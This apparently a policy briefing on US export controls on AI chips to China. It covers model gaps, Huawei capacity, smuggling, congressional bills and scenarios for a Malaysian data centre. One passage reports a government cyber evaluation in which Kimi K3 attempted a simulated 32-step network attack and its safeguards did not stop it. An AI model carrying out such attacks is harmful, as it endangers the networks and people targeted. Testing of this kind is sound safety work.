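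Other researchers have measured the gap differently. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests to compare American and Chinese models and, separately, models with published weights and closed models. Stanford University's AI Index report gives the gap as a percentage, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, also give percentages.

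| Source | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, published weights | from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Stanford, in Business Today | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Bloomberg's analysts | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | about 3% |

The gaps in test scores are consistent with the gap in months, though they look much smaller. In CAISI's test of difficult science questions, GPT-5.5 got 96% right and V4 Pro got 90%. The difference is only six points, but V4 Pro made two and a half times as many mistakes.

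Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, which took the lead in web-interface code. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text answers, while costing 40% less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" (summarised in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). However, The Decoder reported that K3 solved about 39% of the tasks in Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, where some American models solve close to 90%. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. Chinese models probably match American ones at some popular tasks and trail by half a year or more at the hardest.

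When the United States introduced its first chip controls in October 2022, some experts thought it was at least three years ahead of China, according to Chow. The lead has since shrunk to months. Supporters of sales cite this as proof that the controls failed, while supporters of restriction answer that the lead would have disappeared without them. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra blames distillation for the shrinking lead and says the United States could otherwise have been 12 to 18 months ahead, Seth reports.

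Nobody can observe what China would have built with unlimited chips, and China never faced a complete ban. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. Chinese companies then imported nearly $18 billion of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before Washington stopped those sales in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The lead shrank under leaky controls that Washington kept changing, so it is only limited evidence of what a strict ban would have done.

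### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

The evidence favours restriction most clearly on this question. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates how many Ascend chips Huawei can make from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI considers the main bottleneck.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their computing power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
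| The same in 2028 | about 1 million, with Chinese HBM only | nearly 100 million |

Huawei accounts for a small share of the two companies' combined computing power because it makes few chips and they are weak. The Ascend 950 performs about half as many operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips.

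Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 will depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. It calculates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028, even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories.

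These estimates rest on other estimates, such as how many of the memory chips work, but they would have to be wrong by more than a factor of ten to change the conclusion. McGuire overstated the gap by writing that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. A hundredfold increase on this year's 880,000 would be 88 million, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

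An H200 has the computing power of an H100, so by the same estimates, the 879,868 H200s that BIS had licensed for China by May would add about as much computing power as Huawei's entire production for 2026. Fewer than 100,000 seem to have arrived by late October.

Huawei's chips are more useful for running models than these totals suggest. In a leaked conversation with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips and counted four of them as equal to one of Nvidia's newer ones. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for answering users' requests, where memory speed matters most. For training, one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips. The 16,000 chips could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's current traffic, but Cunningham found no proof that DeepSeek did the main training of V4 on Huawei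 hardware. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried and failed to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

A data-centre company in a third country should not count on Ascend chips as a large-scale alternative, even if it accepts the legal risk described earlier. Huawei cannot meet demand for them in China and has little reason to export many.

### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

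Smuggling could make the debate over sales less important. Using two methods, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI's first estimate starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Almost 90% of that total comes from two cases, an American indictment over servers made by Supermicro and the Megaspeed affair, and no court has established the full amount in either. Epoch AI discounts the allegations for possible errors, then assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of all smuggling. It says the true share could be anywhere between 10% and 80%, which explains much of the estimate's wide range.

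Epoch AI's second method draws on press reports that found dozens of dealers selling banned chips in China. It multiplies the likely number of dealers by the amount each might sell. This gives about 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first method. The two results are close, but both methods rely on some of the same press reports.

The earlier estimates are not fully independent. CNAS counted dealers and their sales for 2024, ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figures to 2025, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

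| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate, in H100s | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Two other checks point to large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese shopping sites, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although sellers may exaggerate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling, but trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

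Supporters of restriction conclude from chip smuggling that Washington should enforce its rules better, while opponents conclude that the rules don't work. Prices give supporters some evidence, since smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would not pay that if the controls had little effect. Opponents can cite the summer of 2025, when demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall after Washington allowed H20 sales again. Legal sales may replace some smuggling, though no study shows how much.

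### Would the Chinese military benefit?

The Chinese military has bought American AI chips and uses Chinese models. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, found 97 AI chips in military purchase records from 2020, nearly all of them designed by American companies. Reuters reported in June 2025, citing a senior American official, that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in the military's procurement records.

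Cyberattacks are one military use that outsiders can test. In July, British and American government testers asked Kimi K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

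Huang has argued that China's military does not need American chips and would not rely on them. He is partly right. A military that only wants to run K3 needs about ten H200s, and no export control can keep ten chips out of a country that smuggles in hundreds of thousands. The controls could still limit how many copies the military runs at once and how good the next Chinese model is. They affect the military mainly by weakening civilian industry, so restrictions broad enough to matter also hit companies with no military business. Purchase records leave out secret projects, so nobody outside government can tell how much computing power the military uses or what it would do with more.

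### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Huawei's AI chip output has grown quickly under the controls, from about 800,000 in 2025 to an expected 1.5 million this year. Other Chinese suppliers are growing too. Shares in the memory maker CXMT rose almost 500% on their first day of trading in July, and ByteDance has agreed to buy $7 billion of its products. A Huawei executive said in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American controls, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

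The progress is real but smaller than such statements suggest. CSET compared Huawei's 2019 Ascend 910 with the later 910B, which SMIC could make in China. CSET attributed only 75% of the advertised maximum gain to better hardware, and found that Huawei had switched on fewer cores on the 910B, probably because of manufacturing problems.

The controls did not necessarily cause the growth of China's chip industry. China began subsidising the industry heavily in 2014 and would have wanted its own AI chips even without the controls. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced chipmaking machines, rather than weak demand, now limit Huawei's output, so orders that move to it from Nvidia cannot raise that output much this year. Over several years, the extra orders help pay for new factories and give lenders a reason to finance them. The argument that controls create a stronger competitor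 is therefore weak for 2026 and better for the 2030s.

The case for allowing sales is strongest for software. Most AI programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. When Chinese developers have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, they find faults and help Huawei fix them. Epoch AI thinks this could improve the chips faster than their specifications suggest, but that the process has only just begun. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes a possible future in which China, rather than America, is at the centre of AI development.

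### Is dependence worth more than denial?

If Chinese developers need Nvidia's chips and software, Washington can threaten to withhold them. SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2025 that most of DeepSeek's models still ran on Western hardware, despite the controls. By Cunningham's calculation, Huawei chips could handle that workload less than a year later. Supporters of sales see this as a warning that the United States is losing customers who depended on it.

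Washington weakens its leverage over Chinese customers whenever it cuts off their supply. When it stopped H20 sales, Chinese companies that had planned around the chip had to look elsewhere. Even after sales resume, a company that has been cut off once has good reason to pay for an alternative, including a worse one. Chinese buyers would value a promise of steady supply, but no American president can bind the next one to keep it.

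Beijing's reluctance to admit H20s and H200s is the hardest fact for supporters of sales to explain. China would be expected to refuse American chips if depending on them mainly helped the United States, and it has refused most of them. Supporters of restriction conclude that China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington sells. Huang's side replies that years of controls made Beijing distrust American suppliers. Both explanations fit the record, because the refusals came only after the controls. Even if the controls caused the distrust, lifting them now might not remove it.

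### What the controls cost American companies

The best evidence on how export controls affect American suppliers comes from Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They compared suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on export control lists with other American companies. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more, a total loss of $130 billion in market value. The suppliers later employed fewer people and earned lower profits, and they cut ties even with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. However, the study mostly covers the years before the AI boom, when few suppliers could replace a lost Chinese customer as easily as Nvidia can now.

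Nvidia's loss of sales in China is large, but so far it has not stopped the company from growing or investing. Its sales of H20s fell by $4 billion in the quarter to July 2025, Geopolitechs reports, but its data-centre computing revenue fell by only 1% from the quarter before and was 50% higher than a year earlier. Huang has estimated that China could be worth $50 billion a year to the company, or $12.5 billion a quarter, which is equal to about 11% of its latest quarterly revenue.

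The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation estimated in 2025 that American chipmakers would cut their research spending by about 24% if they lost all their business in China. This forecast is for an extreme case and covers every kind of chip, so it doesn't measure the effect of the AI controls. It describes the risk to makers of ordinary chips and chipmaking tools better than the risk to Nvidia, which depends less on Chinese customers.

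Nvidia's loss also depends on whether it could sell the same chips to someone else. In 2026 it usually can. Data centres in other countries want more chips than they can get, and memory is so scarce that Nvidia is reducing the amount in its next flagship chip, according to Epoch AI. While these shortages last, high-bandwidth memory and factory capacity not used for China can go into chips for the United States, India or Indonesia. If the boom ended and Nvidia had unsold stock, the controls would cost it much more, and its argument for selling to China would be considerably stronger.

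## How the dispute in Washington could change the rules for third countries

BIS, the president and Congress can each change the American rules on AI chips, at very different speeds.

| Who acts | How | Time to take effect | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | letter to one company | hours | Anthropic's models, June 2026 |
| BIS | published rule | days | remote-access rule, November 2026 |
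| President | tariff proclamation | days | duty on H200-class chips, January 2026 |
| President | agreement with Beijing | weeks | truce extension, autumn 2026 |
| Congress | statute | months or years | defence bill, December 2026 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed an extension of the Affiliates Rule's suspension on 5 November, and it took effect on 9 November. BIS had not considered companies' comments on the rule. The Export Control Reform Act also shields most BIS decisions from ordinary court review, so a foreign company that loses a favourable rule has little chance of getting it back through a lawsuit.

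A statute takes longer to pass, but neither BIS nor the president can repeal it. Congress can override a presidential veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, as it did on 1 January 2021 after Trump vetoed that year's defence bill.

### Who wrote the remote-access rule

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security credited the remote-access rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had reported that a small group was preparing the rule.

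The dispute behind that wording had just become public. On 13 November, the day after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted export restrictions on Megaspeed for months. He said Commerce "has the pen", according to *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026). Three days later, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, 2026).

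Rogelberg (2026) writes in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* that only Commerce had the power to act. But under the EAR, a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by Treasury where appropriate, adds organisations to the Entity List by majority vote. If Bessent described the other departments' views correctly, they should have been able to outvote Commerce. Perhaps nobody called a vote, or Commerce, which chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, delayed the matter. Later in November, Washington added Megaspeed and six affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its trade blacklist, a common name for the Entity List.

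Bessent does not seem to want to stop all sales to China. On 20 November he said that the older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). A week earlier he had said Trump did not want China to get any chips "above H100s". The two remarks are consistent if he meant computing power, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H100. On that reading, the departments disagree less about selling H200s to China than about how strictly to police Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia.

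Treasury wrote the rule, but Commerce still administers it. Wang (2026) points out in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. BIS also handles the licence applications, and the executive order on reviewing them gives a role to Defense, State and Energy but not to Treasury. A data centre in Johor may therefore find BIS more lenient than the rule's text suggests, but it cannot rely on this, because Trump could side with Bessent the next time Treasury and Commerce disagree.

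### The truce with Beijing

Under the trade truce of late 2025, each government suspended some of its measures for a year. Around the time of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, they agreed to extend the truce by two months. Open Magazine's *US-China Extend Trade Truce* (2026) gives the new end date as 10 January 2027.

Each side then had to extend its own suspensions. BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of the April 2025 ban on selling dual-use items to 16 American entities for two months from 10 November, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Chinese exporters must still apply for a licence to supply those entities, so the suspension has replaced a ban with a review of each application.

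*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) lists tariffs, Chinese purchases, rare earths and technology restrictions as issues the extension left for later. American officials complained that rare earth deliveries were falling short. China was buying the soybeans it had promised but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, this time with Vladimir Putin. The three leaders issued a declaration on global security but reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The remote-access rule took effect the same day. Six days later Washington proposed its new duties on China and others over excess manufacturing capacity. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile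 truce* (2026) expect the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington to test the truce.

Third countries take no part in these talks, but the results bind their companies. If the two sides let the truce lapse in January, a distributor in Dubai or Nairobi will have to apply the Affiliates Rule to its own customers. Trump could also order BIS to loosen the remote-access rule as a concession to Xi, and the change could take effect within days.

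### What Congress is about to decide

Congress may soon bar the president from making some of these concessions. Techkoll reports that the final text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Senator Jim Banks has called the package the most extensive export control legislation in American history.

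Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill by October. The merged text was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, and both chambers must then vote on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures are likely to become law. Leaders might still tie the bill to a stopgap budget, which could delay it.

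| Bill | What it would do | Position on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | in the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | let BIS control remote use itself | passed by the House, not by the Senate |
| GAIN AI Act | put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones | dropped from last year's defence bill |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would change little at first. BIS already applies a presumption of denial to licences for exporting the B200 to China, and Faisal writes that the Act's ban would not cover the H200. But today Trump could offer Xi Blackwell chips and have BIS license them. If he signed the defence bill on 20 December and the ban began that day, he could not make that offer before June 2028.

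Some members of Congress also want Congress to review individual licences for chip sales to China, as it already reviews large arms sales. Congress can block an arms sale by passing a resolution, but the president can veto it, and Congress has never stopped a sale that way. A similar review of chip licences would probably delay and publicise them more often than block them.

The Remote Access Security Act matters more to data centres in third countries. Its sponsor, the Republican representative Michael Lawler, complained that China can "access our tech through the cloud". The act would bring remote access under export control, so an operator that continues an existing service could no longer argue that it has exported nothing. It could also cover Chinese customers of data centres in Virginia.

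The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the 2025 defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law. The Act's supporters have since got part of what they wanted through BIS's January 2026 rule, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. BIS could drop that condition as quickly as it added it.

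The Congress elected in November meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed both chambers by then lapse, so Lawler would have to reintroduce the Remote Access Security Act and get it through the House again. Committee chairs may also change, and whoever leads the House Foreign Affairs Committee will have the same power to publish licensing records that Brian Mast used. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense oversight. Both parties include supporters of restriction, so a change of majority would probably affect who questions officials more than how Congress votes on chips.

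### How the five diversion-risk countries have responded

Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, has told its companies to obey the American rules while trying to keep Chinese investors. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also wanted Washington to clarify the licensing rules and how they apply to data centres that serve third parties. He said "We cannot simply accuse" tenants of re-exporting chips unlawfully, as he had not yet received evidence of it.

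By 1 December the government had ordered all 117 approved data-centre projects not to host the seven Megaspeed companies, lease capacity to them or do other business with them. Johari also asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he told parliament Malaysia could not enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". Washington should find it easier to provide names for future shipments, since BIS now receives either a licence application or a report for most advanced chips going to Malaysia. But American law normally keeps licence applications confidential, so the two governments would probably have to agree on how Malaysia may use the names.

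Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim limited this cooperation the same day. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies may go only to the United States. He refused any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets.

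Anwar was talking about chips made in Malaysia, whereas the November rule concerns chips that data centres there import or already use. Malaysia can therefore keep its promise to Chinese investors without getting them any Nvidia chips. A Chinese company may build a data centre in Johor, but BIS may still refuse to let anyone supply it. Malaysia seems to be preparing for both outcomes. Techkoll reported on 9 December that the country was building two separate national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese.

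Singapore has emphasised enforcement. It has investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. It had already charged three men with fraud in another server case in February 2025. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, objected far more openly to the American tariff investigation, and called the claims of excess capacity in Singapore "misguided and wrong", according to The Straits Times. Singapore can offer Washington customs records and prosecutions, which may be more useful to BIS than promises from the companies.

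Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have played a smaller part in the public argument, but they have similar interests. One of the deals at stake is Indosat's arrangement in Jakarta with a Shanghai company. In December 2025, TikTok announced a data centre in the Brazilian state of Ceará, with planned investment of more than 200 billion reais. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has its head office in Beijing, so if a ByteDance subsidiary buys advanced chips for the site, the seller needs a licence under the headquarters rule. The exception for recommender systems would not help, because it applies only to the remote-access rule.

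All five countries could ask BIS to take them off the list of diversion risks in return for inspections, customs data or location checks. But BIS has published no criteria for leaving the list. A government that offers inspections should therefore ask BIS for criteria and a date for the decision.

### What the Gulf states gave and received

The Gulf agreements show what a government with more money can get. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Of these, 100,000 would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies' data centres in the Emirates. In return, the Emirates promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to tighten their own technology controls.

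Six months later the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. G42's allowance was about a third of the yearly number in the preliminary agreement. Even if each chip counts only as a B200, each company's allowance has a combined TPP of 1.26 billion, well above the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year cap for a whole country.

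The Emirates and Saudi Arabia received permission for particular purchases, not an exemption. Both remain in a controlled country group, so their companies need authorisation for further chips, and Washington can slow approvals if it is unhappy with promised investments or with Chinese partners. G42 had given up Huawei equipment before it got the chips.

Malaysia could not match the Gulf's investments, but it does about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing, which American chip companies need. It should still be careful about asking for the Gulf's terms. Under the present rules, Malaysian companies need licences but face no national limit, and American companies can import as many chips as they like. If Washington instead allowed Malaysia 100,000 chips a year with the Emirati split, Malaysian companies would share 20,000, and one operator replacing 4,000 H200s with the same number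 of new chips would use a fifth of their share. Malaysia would do better to seek removal from the list, or a promise from Washington to decide licence applications within a fixed time.

The European Union has a looser arrangement. In an August 2025 joint statement, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States promised to try to make exports easier once those requirements were in place. No EU member is on the diversion-risk list, so the statement mainly protects against future controls. The EU's current complaints are about the MATCH Act and access to American models.

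### Three dates in early 2027

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 January | the truce and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule end unless the governments extend them |
| 19 January | comments on the remote-access rule close |
| 17 February | data centres with large existing services for Chinese customers need a licence |

The first date is a Sunday. In November BIS filed its extension four days before the deadline, so companies should check the Federal Register's public inspection page from about 6 January.

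Foreign companies and governments can comment on the remote-access rule too. A Malaysian operator could ask BIS to settle how the threshold applies when a data centre has several Chinese customers.

### A Malaysian operator in three possible futures

The forecast below uses new thresholds invented for the calculation. The operator is the Kuala Lumpur company that has 4,000 H200 chips in Johor and rents 1,500 of them to a customer with a parent company in Shanghai for about $33 million a year.

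Suppose the supporters of restriction win, and BIS halves the threshold to 6 million TPP and replaces case-by-case review of these services with a presumption of denial. The operator could then provide Chinese customers with up to 378 chips without a licence, which in practice means 47 servers with 376 chips. It would have to find new tenants for the other 1,124, which bring in about $24.6 million a year. If the Senate also passed the Remote Access Security Act, the operator could no longer argue that an existing service falls outside export control. Two early signs would be the return of the Affiliates Rule on 10 January, which would show that the administration was willing to risk the truce, and the addition of a sixth country to the list of diversion risks.

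If the supporters of conditional sale win, BIS might double the threshold to 24 million TPP after reading the comments. The 1,500 H200s provide about 23.7 million, so the operator could keep the whole contract without a licence. But it might still lose the customer if H200s became easy to buy in Shanghai. Huang, back at Nvidia, has told Congress that China should be able to buy earlier generations of chips. At the duty-paid price calculated earlier, 1,500 H200s would cost about $55 million, or roughly 20 months' rent, so a customer that needs them for three years might prefer to buy them if Beijing allowed the imports. One sign that this is becoming more likely would be Nvidia including licensed sales to China in its next quarterly forecast, probably in late February.

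In the third future, Washington keeps bargaining case by case. The text of the remote-access rule stays the same, the two governments extend the truce by a few more months, and BIS decides each application on the customer, the safeguards and perhaps the state of relations with Malaysia. Suppose the operator gets its licence ten weeks after the February deadline. Until then it can provide the Shanghai customer with only 752 chips, and if the other 748 sit idle, the operator loses about $3.1 million. BIS might also require monthly reports on the customer or limit the licence to a year. The first signs of this future would be another short extension of the truce in early January and an agreement with Malaysia on the list of importers.

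The third scenario seems the most likely, at least until the spring. Both governments chose a short extension over a settlement in September, the Shenzhen meeting did not change that, and Trump has avoided choosing between Bessent and Lutnick. The defence bill would narrow the negotiations by banning Blackwell sales to China, but BIS could still decide how many H200s a Shanghai company may rent in Johor. The operator should therefore limit its rental contracts with Chinese customers to the term of its licence.
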